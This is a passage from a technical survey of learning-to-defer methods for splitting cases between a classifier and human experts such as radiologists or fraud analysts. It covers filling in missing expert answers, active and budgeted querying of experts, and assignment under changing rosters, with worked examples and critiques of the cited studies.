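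Errors in the reference affect comparisons between experts less. If mistakes are independent and the reference is right 90% of the time, the better expert still scores higher, but the gap shrinks by a fifth, and telling the two apart takes about 50% more answers. Comparisons with the classifier are more of a concern, because a classifier trained on the panel's labels can learn the panel's habits and be marked correct for mistakes that an independent expert would avoid.

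Some departments have no panel to provide true labels. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) describes a system that combines the experts' answers into substitute labels. In one simulation, each of two experts was always right on one group of cases and right only 20% of the time on the other. The system reached 92% accuracy, although no classifier alone could have exceeded 75%. It began with weights that matched each expert to the cases they suited, and without them it would have had no basis for choosing when the two disagreed. If a hospital guessed those weights wrongly, it would train its system on the weaker doctor's mistakes, and its records would then show her as the reliable one.

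## Training when most expert answers are missing

A department that can get only a few answers from each doctor could use software to predict the rest. In 2022, Leitão and colleagues wrote that learning to defer needs a human answer for every training case, unless there is some way to fill in the missing ones. Several methods now fill them in by learning from the collected answers which cases an expert tends to get right, then predicting the answers that expert never gave. They train the deferral system on the collected and predicted answers together. These methods still need a true label for every training case, unlike *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024), which uses several noisy annotations per case and no clean label.

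### Predicting whether one expert would be right

An early version came from Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*. It has three steps:

1. An image network learns the task from the true labels, which the department needs for its classifier anyway. Its inner layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, and images of the same class tend to get similar lists.
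2. A small predictor takes these features and estimates whether the expert would be right. It doesn't try to predict her exact answer, because with twenty classes there are nineteen ways to be wrong, and a few dozen answers can't show which one she favours.
3. The predictor goes through the images she never saw. If it predicts that she would be right, the method records the true label as her answer. If not, it records one of the other labels at random.

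The predictor also learns from the unanswered images, using a technique called FixMatch. FixMatch makes two copies of an image, one slightly altered and one heavily distorted. If the predictor is confident about the slightly altered copy, its prediction becomes the training target for the distorted one.

Hemmer and colleagues simulated two experts on CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes merged into twenty groups. One expert knew 90 of the hundred classes and the other knew 60. With only 120 expert answers for 40,000 training images, Mozannar and Sontag's joint training reached about 99% of the accuracy it had when every image had an expert answer. Hemmer and colleagues' method also worked with a real radiologist, who had judged 2,350 chest X-rays for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. With twelve of the radiologist's answers, six per class, three deferral methods reached an average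 of 98.96% of their full-data accuracy. All three were more accurate than either the radiologist or the classifier alone.

Reporting a system's accuracy as a percentage of the fully trained system's accuracy makes the loss look small. If a person alone is right on 90% of cases and the fully trained system on 93%, a system that reaches 99% of full accuracy is right on 92.1% and has lost almost a third of the gain from deferring.

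It is also unclear how much the predictor learned about the radiologist. Hemmer and colleagues measured this with the F0.5 score, which penalises wrongly predicting that the expert is right more than the opposite mistake. The score was 92.3% with 8 answers and 92.0% with 500. If the predictor had been learning her particular weaknesses, the extra answers should have raised the score. It may have learned little more than that she is usually right. The same doubt applies to the simulated expert who knew 90 classes. Always predicting "right" would score at least 92% for that expert, and the method scored 92% to 95% with 40 answers. The evidence is better for the expert who knew 60 classes, for whom always predicting "right" would score above 65% and the method scored 80%.

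FixMatch helped most when expert answers were scarce. With 5,000 answers from the weaker expert, it did worse than a standard classifier trained on the same features and only the real answers (87% against 89%).

Hemmer and colleagues also checked whether generated answers widened the accuracy gaps between groups of patients, and found no systematic effect. The gap between men and women shrank with two of the deferral methods and grew slightly with the third. The gap between age groups grew with all three, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points, so a hospital should probably do its own check of the age gap.

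### One predictor for a whole population

Hemmer's method needs a new predictor for every expert. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, by Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, trains a single predictor for all experts and gives it a description of the expert in question.

As before, the team trains an image network on the true labels and then freezes it. An encoder with attention, like the one in L2D-Pop, turns a small context set from each expert into a description of that expert. The predictor uses this description and the new image's features to estimate whether the expert would be right.

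Training adds up two losses for each expert $e$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{e}\left(\mathcal{L}^{e}_{\text{answered}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{e}_{\text{unanswered}}\right)$$

The first compares the predictor's output with the expert's real record. The second is the FixMatch loss, which counts an image only if the predictor gives "right" or "wrong" a probability of at least 95%. Suppose the predictor gives doctor B a 97% chance of being right on the first copy of a film she never read. "Right" then becomes the target for the distorted copy, and if the predictor gives "right" only 80% on that copy, the film adds $-\log 0.80=0.22$ to the loss. If the predictor had given "right" 90% on the first copy, the film would add nothing.

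The trained predictor then uses Hemmer's rule to generate an answer for every expert on every image. An L2D-Pop system trains on these answers and reuses the encoder.

The CIFAR-10 test had ten simulated experts, each always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. In the hardest setting, each expert had answered 20 images, two per class, for a total of 200 answers. Complete answers for the 50,000 training images would number 500,000. Ramgolam and colleagues report that 50 answers per expert closed most of the gap to a system trained on all the real answers. On traffic signs, with 86 answers per expert, experts were right on 95.0% of the cases that the attention version sent them, the same as with complete answers. The savings apply only to training, because the tests still used a context set of 50 real answers to describe each expert.

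These experts are unusually easy to learn about because each one is always right or always wrong within a class, so one answer per class is enough to establish her accuracy. We would learn much less from two answers per class by a doctor who is right 80% of the time in every class. She would get both right in about 64% of the classes, one right in 32% and neither in 4%. The predictor's data would make her look like a specialist with about six perfect classes, although her skill is the same everywhere.

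The features make the task even easier because the image network learned to separate classes, so it is simple to draw a boundary between the classes an expert knows and those she doesn't. If her mistakes came from blurred images or unusual patients, the features might not contain the relevant information. Hemmer's simulated experts were a somewhat harder test because their strengths depended on the hundred original classes, while the network had learned only the twenty groups.

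Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a "clean" starting set, in which an expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on each type of input, but few doctors' answers would be that consistent.

### Missing answers as hidden variables

Both methods fill in the missing expert answers before they train the deferral system, so that training can't correct errors in the filled-in answers. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) train everything together. Their model assumes that either the classifier or one of the experts was chosen for each case, and that the true label came from the chosen one's answer. It treats both the choice and the uncollected answers as hidden variables.

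Expectation-maximisation is a standard way to fit a model with hidden variables. It alternates between an E-step, which estimates the hidden variables using the current networks, and an M-step, which trains the networks as if those estimates were data. The networks here are the classifier, a gating network that acts as the deferral rule, and one network per expert that predicts that expert's answers.

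Write $g_n$ for the share the gating network gives to option $n$, $m_n$ for that option's answer and $f_j(m)$ for the predicted probability that expert $j$ would answer $m$. The E-step repeats two updates:

$$q(\text{pick }n)\;\propto\;g_n\,\exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}\,[\log P(y\mid m_n)]\big),\qquad q(m_j)\;\propto\;f_j(m_j)\,P(y\mid m_j)^{\,q(\text{pick }j)}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. $P(y\mid m)$ is high if the answer matches the true label and low otherwise. It can't be exactly zero, because the logarithm would be infinite, so Nguyen and colleagues smooth it.

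In this example, a chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia has three possible diagnoses. Doctor A called it normal, and doctor B never read it. The gating network starts with shares of 0.40 for the classifier and 0.30 for each doctor. The classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.50, and B's network predicts a 0.80 chance that she would say pneumonia. $P(y\mid m)$ is 0.90 for a matching answer and 0.05 for any other.

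The classifier's weight is $0.40\times0.50=0.200$, and A's is $0.30\times0.05=0.015$. B's answer is unknown, so the update averages the logarithms: $0.8\log0.90+0.2\log0.05=-0.68$. Her weight is $0.30\times e^{-0.68}=0.151$. Dividing the three weights by their sum gives 0.55, 0.04 and 0.41. The second update revises the estimate of B's answer. The value for pneumonia is $0.80\times0.90^{0.41}=0.766$ and the value for the other two diagnoses together is $0.20\times0.05^{0.41}=0.058$, so her chance of saying pneumonia is now 0.93.

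Nguyen and colleagues repeat the updates ten times:

| | Start | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's share | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Doctor A's share | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Doctor B's share | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Chance that B would say pneumonia | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The M-step then moves the gating network towards the three final shares and B's network towards 0.95.

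B's estimated skill on this film has risen from 80% to 95%, although she never looked at it. This happens because the method assumes that the true label came from whichever option was picked. If B might have been picked, the label is evidence about what she would have said. In a hospital, the label comes from a panel or a biopsy, so it isn't evidence about B. If her network had started at 30% because she misread similar films, ten rounds would still have raised its estimate to 43%. Training on her real answers to other films counteracts this bias, so it should matter most for the experts with the fewest answers, whom the method is meant to help.

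### Limiting each expert's share of the work

Between the E-step and the M-step, the method can also control workload. The department sets a lower and an upper limit on each option's average share, and the method finds the closest set of shares within those limits. It does this by multiplying each option's share by a factor that is the same for every case, then rescaling.

Suppose B's shares on two films are 0.52 and 0.80, an average of 0.66, and the department wants that average to be at most 0.50. A factor of 0.48 reduces her shares to 0.34 and 0.66. She keeps more of the film where she had the larger share. A fee for B's time would also reduce her load, but Nguyen and colleagues found that tuning fees to reach a chosen workload took many attempts and sometimes failed.

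They tested the limits on the Chaoyang colon tissue images, with three pathologists who were right 91%, 87% and 99% of the time and a classifier meant to handle a quarter of the cases itself. Without limits on the individual pathologists, the best one received 46% of all images. With equal limits, each received between 23% and 26%, and accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.4%. They argue the small loss is worth accepting, since overwork would probably lower the best pathologist's accuracy anyway. They cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a case on a day when he read 162, compared with an average of 50.

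The limits apply only during training. Afterwards the gating network decides each case by itself, so the actual workloads can differ from the intended ones. In a test with two pathologists, each meant to get 25% of the images, one got 25% and the other 20%.

### Results with 30% to 70% of the answers missing

Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives. One ignores the missing answers and lets the gating network choose only among experts who answered the case. The other fills them in beforehand with FixMatch. The figures are system accuracy averaged over every share of cases the classifier might keep:

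| Data set and answers removed | Ignore missing answers | Fill in with FixMatch | Hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 72.8% | 67.4% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 70% | 67.7% | 66.5% | 71.2% |
| Chaoyang, 30% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 90.5% |
| Chaoyang, 70% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| MiceBone, 30% | 79.7% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| MiceBone, 70% | 81.3% | 82.6% | 83.1% |

On CIFAR-100, filling in the missing answers beforehand was worse than ignoring the gaps. The two simulated experts were always right on ten of the twenty groups and wrong half the time, at random, on the other ten. On those ten, an expert could be right about one image and wrong about a nearly identical one, so no predictor could learn when the expert would be wrong. FixMatch did better on MiceBone, where the annotators are real. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to Hemmer's method, because the baseline trained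 a separate image classifier to imitate each expert and apparently left out the features learned from true labels. In Hemmer's own tests, FixMatch did much worse without those features.

The hidden-variable method did best in every row, but some of these results are hard to explain by successful guessing of the missing answers. With no answers missing, all the methods are identical and score 89.5% on Chaoyang and 79.6% on MiceBone. With 30% of the answers missing, the hidden-variable method scored almost four points higher than that on MiceBone. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such reversals mainly to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. The expert networks may also smooth out noise in the recorded answers, which would help even when none are missing.

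The true labels on Chaoyang are the majority vote of the same three pathologists, so they also reveal some of the hidden answers. If one pathologist disagreed with the majority, the other two must have voted for it, so a removed answer from either must match the true label. The E-step shifts its estimates of missing answers towards the true label, which is a good guess on Chaoyang but a worse one when the labels come from another source.

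Even after removing 70% of the Chaoyang answers, these experiments have about 1,200 per pathologist, far more than in the setting with 20 answers per expert. The method also needs a separate network for each expert. Training with MiceBone's eight annotators took 12.8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 4.4 hours when ignoring the missing answers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping similar experts or using one network with a description of each expert, as Ramgolam and colleagues later did.

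### What a generated answer is worth

A generated answer contains no new information about the expert. Suppose a doctor has read 20 images of a certain kind and got 14 right. Her accuracy on that kind is about 70%, give or take 20 points. If the department generates 980 more answers with the same success rate, the total is 700 right out of 1,000, and the estimate looks accurate to within 3 points. The real uncertainty is still 20 points. Generated answers can reduce it only by relying on an assumption, usually that she does equally well on images with similar features.

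The methods of Hemmer and Ramgolam make this worse by rounding. Their predictors choose whichever of "right" and "wrong" is more likely, so if a predictor gives the doctor the same 70% chance of being right on each of the 980 films, it marks the doctor "right" on all of them. The completed table then shows 994 right out of 1,000. If the classifier is right on 85% of these films, the system will defer them all to the doctor and accuracy will fall to 70%. Rounding does no harm when experts are always right or always wrong within a class, so the CIFAR-10 test could not reveal this problem. A simple remedy is to weight deferral in the loss by the predicted probability instead of by 1 or 0.

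Confident mistakes are harder to fix. A doctor might read adult films well but often miss pneumonia in children, who make up 5% of the films. A random set of 20 films has a 36% chance of including no children. Features trained to recognise pneumonia may place the two kinds of film close together, so the predictor assigns a high probability to her being right on both. Its predictions for children's films then pass the 95% threshold and become training targets, which raises its confidence further. The deferral system is trained on these generated answers as if she had given them. Nguyen and colleagues make the same criticism of two-stage methods, but joint training would not reveal her weakness either if her recorded answers included no children's films.

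Drawing wrong answers at random does not affect the softmax and L2D-Pop losses, which use only whether the expert was right. It does affect methods that use the answers themselves, such as the segregativity score of Bary and colleagues, or an encoder whose context sets include generated answers. It would also make a committee's majority vote look safer than it is, because real doctors often confuse the same pairs of diseases. With seven diagnoses, two doctors whose wrong answers are random will agree on only one in six of the films they both misread.

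All of these studies also kept a random subset of answers, sometimes with equal numbers per class. Answers are rarely missing this way in hospital records. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) defines the usual weaker condition, "missing at random", for a related problem. Under this condition, whether a label is present may depend on what is already known about the case, but not on the missing value itself. A doctor who hands over the films she finds confusing breaks this condition if the records don't show why, and the answers generated for her will then be more accurate than her own would have been.

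A department can check for such errors by holding back some real answers and comparing them with the predictions. By Hoeffding's inequality, fifty held-back answers would measure the predictor's accuracy only to within about 19 percentage points, which is enough to catch a predictor that fails badly but not one that misses a rare weakness. The department could also skip generating answers and compare the predictor's estimate directly with the classifier's confidence, as the best deferral rule does. Generating answers is worthwhile mainly for joint training, which lets a small classifier leave some cases to the experts. Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer, the method from Strong and colleagues, also needs no expert answers on the training images. If the estimates are too uncertain for any of these approaches, the department has to collect more real answers.

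## Choosing which expert answers to pay for

A department that needs more real answers can choose which ones to buy. In ordinary *active learning*, a system limits the cost of training a classifier by paying for true labels only on the cases most likely to improve it. DeSalvo and colleagues adapted this idea to deferral. In their problem, the department already has the true labels, and for each training film it decides which doctor to ask, if any. It can then compare the doctor's answer with the true label to see whether the doctor was right.

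### One round of the algorithm

In the two-stage version, the classifier is already trained and counts as one of the experts. The algorithm starts with a large collection of candidate deferral rules, each of which uses a softmax to divide each film into shares among the experts. If rule $r$ gives expert $k$ a share $s$ of film $x$, its loss for that expert is $\ell(r,x,k)=-\log s$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A rule's total loss on a film is the sum of $\ell$ over the experts who read it correctly, so a good rule gives large shares to experts who tend to be right.

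The algorithm takes the films one at a time:

1. For each expert, it finds the largest disagreement among the rules still in the collection, $p_k=\max_{r,r'}\{\ell(r,x,k)-\ell(r',x,k)\}$.
2. It picks one expert at random, with equal chances.
3. It asks that expert with probability $p_k$, and otherwise moves on to the next film.
4. It gives any answer a weight of one divided by the chance of having asked for it.
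5. It discards every rule whose average weighted loss is more than a set margin above the lowest.

Suppose there are four experts and the algorithm picks doctor B. Three rules remain, and their losses for B on this film are 0.10, 0.22 and 0.30. The largest disagreement is 0.20, so the algorithm asks B with probability 0.2. The chance of picking B and then asking her was $\frac14\times0.2=0.05$, so her answer gets a weight of 20:

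| Rule | Loss for B | Added to the rule's total if B was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 6.0 |

If B was wrong, the film adds nothing to any rule, although the department has still paid for the answer.

The query probability depends on the image and the expert but not on the true label, which the algorithm uses only to check whether the expert's answer is correct. A department that already has a classifier could therefore establish true labels after querying the experts, and only for the films it asked about.

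### Why the weights remove bias and add variance

The algorithm asks mostly about films on which the rules disagree, so the answers it collects are not a random sample. The weights correct for this. B's answer has a 5% chance of entering the record, and if she is right, it counts 20 times when it does. Rule 1's expected total for this film is therefore $0.05\times2.0=0.10$, the same as its loss if the department were certain to ask B.

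This is inverse-probability weighting, the same correction that a hospital's old readings need. Here the algorithm sets the probabilities itself, so the bias in its selection is known exactly, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains. DeSalvo and colleagues took the approach from *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), which points out that many earlier methods might never find the best predictor, even with an unlimited budget for labels.

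The price is a noisier estimate. If the chance of asking is $\pi$ and the loss is $\ell$, the weighted value is $\ell/\pi$ with probability $\pi$ and zero otherwise, so its variance is

$$\ell^2\left(\frac1\pi-1\right)$$

With $\pi=0.05$, the standard deviation is about 4.4 times the loss. On 100 similar films that B would read correctly, the department would buy about five answers, and the standard deviation of the average would still be 44% of the true value. On 20 such films, the department would have a 36% chance of buying no answers from B.

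Setting the query probability $p_k$ equal to the largest disagreement limits the effect of large weights. The algorithm only needs the differences between rules' losses to decide which rules to discard. In the table, the weighted difference between rules 1 and 3 is 4.0, which equals the number of experts. A weighted difference cannot be larger than this, because $p_k$ is at least as large as the gap between any two remaining rules. If the largest disagreement were 0.001, an answer would have a weight of 4,000, but the rules' losses would differ by at most 0.001, so the weighted difference would still be at most 4.

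This limit applies only to the rules in the collection. A hospital might later use the same answers to train a different kind of network. Its losses could differ much more on the heavily weighted films, so a few answers could determine the result.

### What the theory guarantees

With $J$ experts, $N$ candidate rules and an accepted failure rate of $\delta$, the margin for discarding a rule after $t$ films is

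$$\Delta_t=(J+1)\sqrt{\frac{8}{t}\,\log\frac{2t(t+1)N^2}{\delta}}$$

DeSalvo and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best rule is never discarded and the final rule's expected loss after $T$ films is within $2\Delta_{T-1}$ of the best rule's. This margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of films, as it would if the department had bought every answer.

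The guarantee is very loose at realistic sizes. With four experts, 2,048 rules, 10,000 films and a failure rate of 5%, the margin is 0.86. Twice the margin is 1.72, which is uninformative as a bound because the loss only ranges from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing a loss within 0.1 of the best would take about 3.9 million films.

Another bound limits the expected number of queries:

$$4\theta K\left(\mathcal{E}^*T+O\!\left((J+1)\sqrt{T\log(NT/\delta)}\right)\right)$$

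Here $\mathcal{E}^*$ is the best rule's expected loss. The number $\theta$ measures how much rules close to the best one can still disagree about individual films, and $K$ measures how much of that disagreement the experts' answers might fail to reveal. If $\mathcal{E}^*$ is zero, the number of answers needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of films, so four times as many films need about twice as many answers, while a full table would need four times as many. A sharper version of the proof reduces the growth to a power of $\log T$.

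If $\mathcal{E}^*$ is above zero, the term $\mathcal{E}^*T$ eventually dominates the bound, which then grows in proportion to the number of films. $\mathcal{E}^*$ will usually be above zero because it measures surrogate loss rather than the share of mistakes, and the logistic loss cannot reach zero on a film that two experts both read correctly. A deferral rule that makes no mistakes is therefore not enough to guarantee the square-root rate.

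### When every expert is wrong

The bound on queries assumes that at least one expert is right on every case. If all the experts misread a film, the film adds nothing to any rule's loss, whichever expert the department asks. The rules can keep disagreeing about such films, and the department can keep paying for answers that never show which rule is better. DeSalvo and colleagues call the assumption mild and suggest adding experts until it holds. Four doctors who were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes would all be wrong on only 16 films in 10,000, but real doctors' mistakes overlap.

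With three or more experts, even this assumption does not seem to be enough. Suppose one rule gives doctors A, B and C shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. If only A reads the film correctly, both rules have the same loss, although they disagree strongly about B and C. In the bound, $K$ is the ratio of the largest possible difference in loss to the smallest, which is now zero, so $K$ has no upper limit. The paper's argument that $K$ stays finite relies on the correct experts being typical of the whole group, which they may not be. The guarantee on the final rule's loss does not involve $K$, so this problem does not affect it.

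### Keeping track of the remaining rules

A linear model has infinitely many possible rules, so the algorithm can't check them one by one. With a suitable loss, it can find the lowest loss and the largest disagreement by solving two convex optimisation problems for each film, which standard software does efficiently. For neural networks, DeSalvo and colleagues suggest approximating both values by ordinary training. If this underestimates the largest disagreement, the query probability will be too low. The weights will still be correct for the answers the department buys, but the limit on the weighted differences will no longer hold.

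The experiments avoided the difficulty by using a fixed pool of 2,048 or 4,096 logistic regression models, each trained on a random sample of 30 to 500 cases. The algorithm could then compare every remaining rule directly. A department would first have to build such a pool, and would probably need some expert answers for this. In the experiments, the true label alone identified the best expert, so labels could have been enough to build the pool.

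### Results on ten data sets

DeSalvo and colleagues used ten standard data sets, including phishing websites, handwritten digits and printed letters. Six had two classes, and the others had 3, 3, 10 and 26. For each class, the researchers simulated an expert who was always right on cases from that class and guessed on the rest, so every case had at least one expert who was sure to be right.

The algorithm reached about the same system accuracy as a two-stage method that bought every answer, while buying 35% to 40% of the answers on the two-class data sets and less than 30% on the others. Accuracy varied more between runs on the letters data set, which had the most experts.

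Much of this saving comes from never asking more than one expert per case. That limit alone cuts the number of answers to 50% with two experts, 10% with ten and under 4% with 26. With two experts, a result of 35% to 40% means the algorithm still asked somebody about 70% to 80% of the cases. With ten or 26 experts, we can infer little from a figure below 30% about how well the algorithm chose its questions. The tests did not include a system that asks one random expert about every case, so we can't tell how much the disagreement rule contributes to accuracy. We can only tell that the rule requests 20% to 30% fewer answers than such a system would on the two-class data sets.

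The algorithm may also save too little to be practical with human experts. For 10,000 films and two doctors, it would buy 7,000 to 8,000 answers, or about 250 hours of reading at two minutes per film. Estimating both doctors' accuracy in ten competence regions to within 10 percentage points would take at most 3,700 answers.

DeSalvo and colleagues also describe a version for joint training, which adds "no expert" as another option in the random draw. With four experts, a fifth of the films train the classifier, each with a weight of 5, and the rest can only help the system learn about the experts. This seems wasteful, since the department has the true label for every film and could train the classifier on all of them.

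The algorithm also takes films in the order they arrive. A hospital with a labelled archive could instead pick the most useful films from the whole archive. *Active Learning with Importance Sampling* (2019) does this for ordinary active learning. It randomly samples cases from a pool, with probabilities based on what is already known about them.

### Active learning with one expert

Charusaie and colleagues developed an active-learning method for a single expert in 2022. Their algorithm, Disagreement on Disagreements, starts with a set of models that predict when the expert will be right. It finds cases on which the models disagree, asks the expert about a batch of them, and discards every model that any answer contradicts. After several rounds, it uses one of the remaining models to predict whether the expert would be right on the cases it didn't ask about, then trains the classifier and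 the deferral rule.

Suppose a doctor correctly reads every lesion above a certain size and misreads every smaller one. With 1,000 lesions sorted by size, the department can ask the doctor to read the middle one, discard half the possible cut-offs and repeat until it finds the cut-off, after about ten answers. This halving is why the number of answers needed grows logarithmically, as Charusaie and colleagues proved for this case.

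The method relies on the strong assumption that some predictor in the family is right about the expert on every case. If the doctor accidentally misreads one large lesion, the algorithm permanently discards the correct cut-off. The margin used by DeSalvo and colleagues allows for such accidents, but ruling out a predictor then takes more answers.

Charusaie and colleagues first considered requesting expert answers on cases where the deferral rules disagree. This method can stall when several rules are perfect. If the classifier and the doctor both read a film correctly, one perfect rule may keep it and another may defer it, and no answer from the doctor can eliminate either rule. Predicting whether the doctor will be correct avoids this problem, but it may lead to requests for her answers on films where her skill makes no difference because the classifier is already right.

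The test of the algorithm used artificial data with a single feature between 0 and 1. The expert answered correctly when the feature was below 0.3 and incorrectly when it was above, and the labels were predictable only above 0.3. The algorithm needed fewer expert answers than joint or two-stage training to reach a similar error. A single sharp boundary is close to the ideal case for this method, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform with real doctors.

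### Deferral as a budgeted bandit problem

In both methods, the department buys answers for training and uses the deferral rule later. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) instead treats every case as a real decision. The system has a fixed model, one human expert and a total budget $B$ for consulting the expert over $T$ cases.

This is a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which a player learns a machine's payout only by playing it. With bandit feedback, the system receives only the result of whoever decided the case. Reid and colleagues also consider a setting in which the system always receives the model's result, even when an expert decides, and they use that setting in their main experiments.

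Their algorithm estimates the accuracy of the model and the expert on each case, along with the cost of consulting the expert. It then uses the optimistic end of each estimate, so an option with little data gets a chance to prove itself. It defers if

$$\text{expert's estimate}-\text{model's estimate}\;>\;\frac{T}{B}\,\gamma\times\text{estimated cost}$$

The number $\gamma$ rises when spending is ahead of an even pace and falls when it is behind. For example, with 50,000 cases, a budget of 8,000 and $\gamma=0.5$, the system multiplies the cost by 3.125. If the estimates are 0.9 for the expert and 0.7 for the model, the system defers at a cost of 0.05 but not at 0.10.

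Reid and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the reward lost compared with the best fixed policy. They prove that regret grows roughly with $\sqrt T$ if the budget is larger than about $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$, where $T$ is the number of cases and $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features and 50,000 cases, this threshold is about 15,000, ignoring unknown constants. In one of their simulations, the budget was 8,000 and regret still grew more slowly than the number of cases.

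In another simulation, the expert was good exactly where the model was bad. The algorithm did not clearly beat a rule that was given the model's accuracy and deferred whenever it was low. Learning about the expert helped more when the expert's strengths were unrelated to the model's.

DeSalvo and colleagues argue that low regret does not guarantee a good final rule. A bandit algorithm can do well by repeatedly choosing an expert who is good enough, without collecting the answers that would show when someone else is better. They also object that the method covers only one expert and assumes that accuracy follows a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression. Reid and colleagues partly address the second objection by applying the algorithm to features learned by a neural network.

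The choice of method depends mainly on how the doctors' answers will be used. If a hospital pays doctors to read archived films, the active-learning methods fit better, because only the final rule matters. If the readings decide the care of current patients, a wrong choice has immediate consequences, and the bandit method accounts for this.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, question how a system should value an answer. Suppose a doctor overestimates the size of every tumour by about 4 mm, with a further random error of 1 mm, and the software's typical error is 3 mm. The doctor's squared error is about 17 and the software's is 9, so the doctor's answer seems not worth paying for. But if the system subtracts the 4 mm, the doctor's squared error falls to 1. That is 8 lower than the software's, so the answer is worth a fee of up to 8.

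Their method learns such corrections while deciding which answers to buy. A doctor's early results can look poor because the system is still learning how to correct them, and it can't finish learning if it stops asking. The method therefore allows for error in the unfinished correction when it estimates an answer's value. On four test streams, it had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. It predicts numbers rather than classes, and it needs to see the true outcome every time.

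### Buying answers from people

DeSalvo and colleagues mention both language models and human annotators as expensive experts, but their algorithm suits language models better because it can update the collection of rules after every answer. A doctor is unlikely to read one film, wait for the update and then read another.

A department could batch the requests. With four experts and an average query probability of 0.2, each doctor would get about 50 requests from 1,000 films, enough for one long reading session. The weights would still be correct, because they depend only on the probabilities at the time of the request. But the department would buy some answers it didn't need, since an early answer in the batch might have removed the disagreement that prompted a later request. The method of Charusaie and colleagues already works in batches.

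Delay has a similar effect, and a backlog adds a separate penalty. In the queue model of *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, every waiting query adds to this penalty in each round. If the experts finish one query every two rounds on average, clearing a queue of 10 adds 110 units of waiting, and clearing a queue of 20 adds 420. Sending a whole batch of training films to doctors who are also reading patients' films could therefore add a large penalty, even if the fee per answer is low.

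Skipped films are a bigger problem for the weights. Suppose the algorithm requests an answer for a certain kind of film with probability 0.05, but the doctor skips half of these films because they are confusing. The real chance of getting an answer is 0.025, so the correct weight is 1/0.025 = 40. If the system uses 1/0.05 = 20 instead, it counts these films at half their true frequency. The department should ask the doctor to answer every film, even when unsure, or record the skipped films and estimate how often skips occur.

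Fatigue matters more here than in a random sample, because each answer may stand for many others. If doctor B misreads the film in the example because she is tired, the system loses as much evidence in her favour as 20 ordinary films would provide. The requested films also tend to be the ones on which the rules disagree, so a session may be harder than her normal work and tire her sooner. Mixing in some ordinary films and keeping sessions short would help, but both reduce the saving.

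The algorithm also picks every expert equally often, which gives the best guarantee when all answers cost the same. If a consultant's time costs four times as much as a trainee's, the department could pick the consultant less often and give each of the consultant's answers more weight to compensate. If the query probability stayed at 0.2, lowering the chance of picking the consultant from 25% to 10% would raise the weight of each answer from 20 to 50. The department would pay for fewer of the consultant's answers, but each one would have more influence on the final rule.

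## When the set of available experts changes during use

A department may buy a doctor's answers to learn how well that doctor reads films, but the doctor may be off duty when the next film arrives. On some nights two doctors are on duty instead of five, a consultant has time for only ten films, or somebody new is covering the shift. The simplest remedy is to ignore absent doctors' scores and give each film to the best-scoring option that remains.

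### When the next best is good enough

When an expert is away, the system can choose the remaining option with the highest score, provided the scores rank all the options by their chance of being right. Suppose that on a certain film doctor B is right 90% of the time, doctor C 80% and the classifier 70%. If B is away, the film goes to C, the best choice available. Removing B doesn't change the order of the others, so the department doesn't need to retrain anything. The softmax, one-vs-all and decoupled losses all produce such a ranking if training is perfect.

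Training with some newer losses identifies the best option but doesn't reliably rank the others. In the earlier PiCCE example with ten equally accurate doctors, the second-ranked doctor had a share of only 0.08. If the top-ranked doctor went home, films would go to a classifier that is right 70% of the time, even though the second doctor reads them correctly 80% of the time. The 2025 loss of Mao and colleagues is lowest when the best option has all the weight, so the order of the others is arbitrary. A department with a changing roster therefore has a reason to prefer a separate accuracy estimate for each doctor.

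Joint training can leave the classifier weak on the films it would normally defer to a particular doctor, and good estimates don't help with those films when that doctor is away. For this reason, Alves, Leitão and colleagues argue in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that joint training is unsuitable for real deployments. They train the classifier separately on all the cases, which gives up the benefit of specialising but keeps it usable when experts are away.

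The next-best rule also cannot assign films to a newcomer, who has no score, and it wastes busy doctors' time. If it treats a doctor with a full list as absent, her list fills with the first suitable films to arrive, even if she would have made more difference on later ones.

### Planning a batch around known shifts

Alves and colleagues designed their method, DeCCaF, for fraud teams whose shifts and capacities are known in advance. For each past case, it needs the true label and only one analyst's answer. It uses this data to train a single model of the whole team, which estimates the chance that a given analyst would be right on a given case. Because the team shares one model, estimates for analysts with few recorded answers can draw on patterns common to the team.

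The department then divides its work into batches, such as one day's cases, and states how many cases each analyst can take in each batch. An absent analyst gets a zero. If $\hat P_{ia}$ is the estimated chance that option $a$ is right on case $i$, and $A_{ia}$ is 1 if that option gets the case and 0 otherwise, the assignment solves

$$\max_A\;\sum_i\sum_a \hat P_{ia}A_{ia}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_a A_{ia}=1\;\text{ for every case},\qquad \sum_i A_{ij}\le H_j\;\text{ for every analyst}$$

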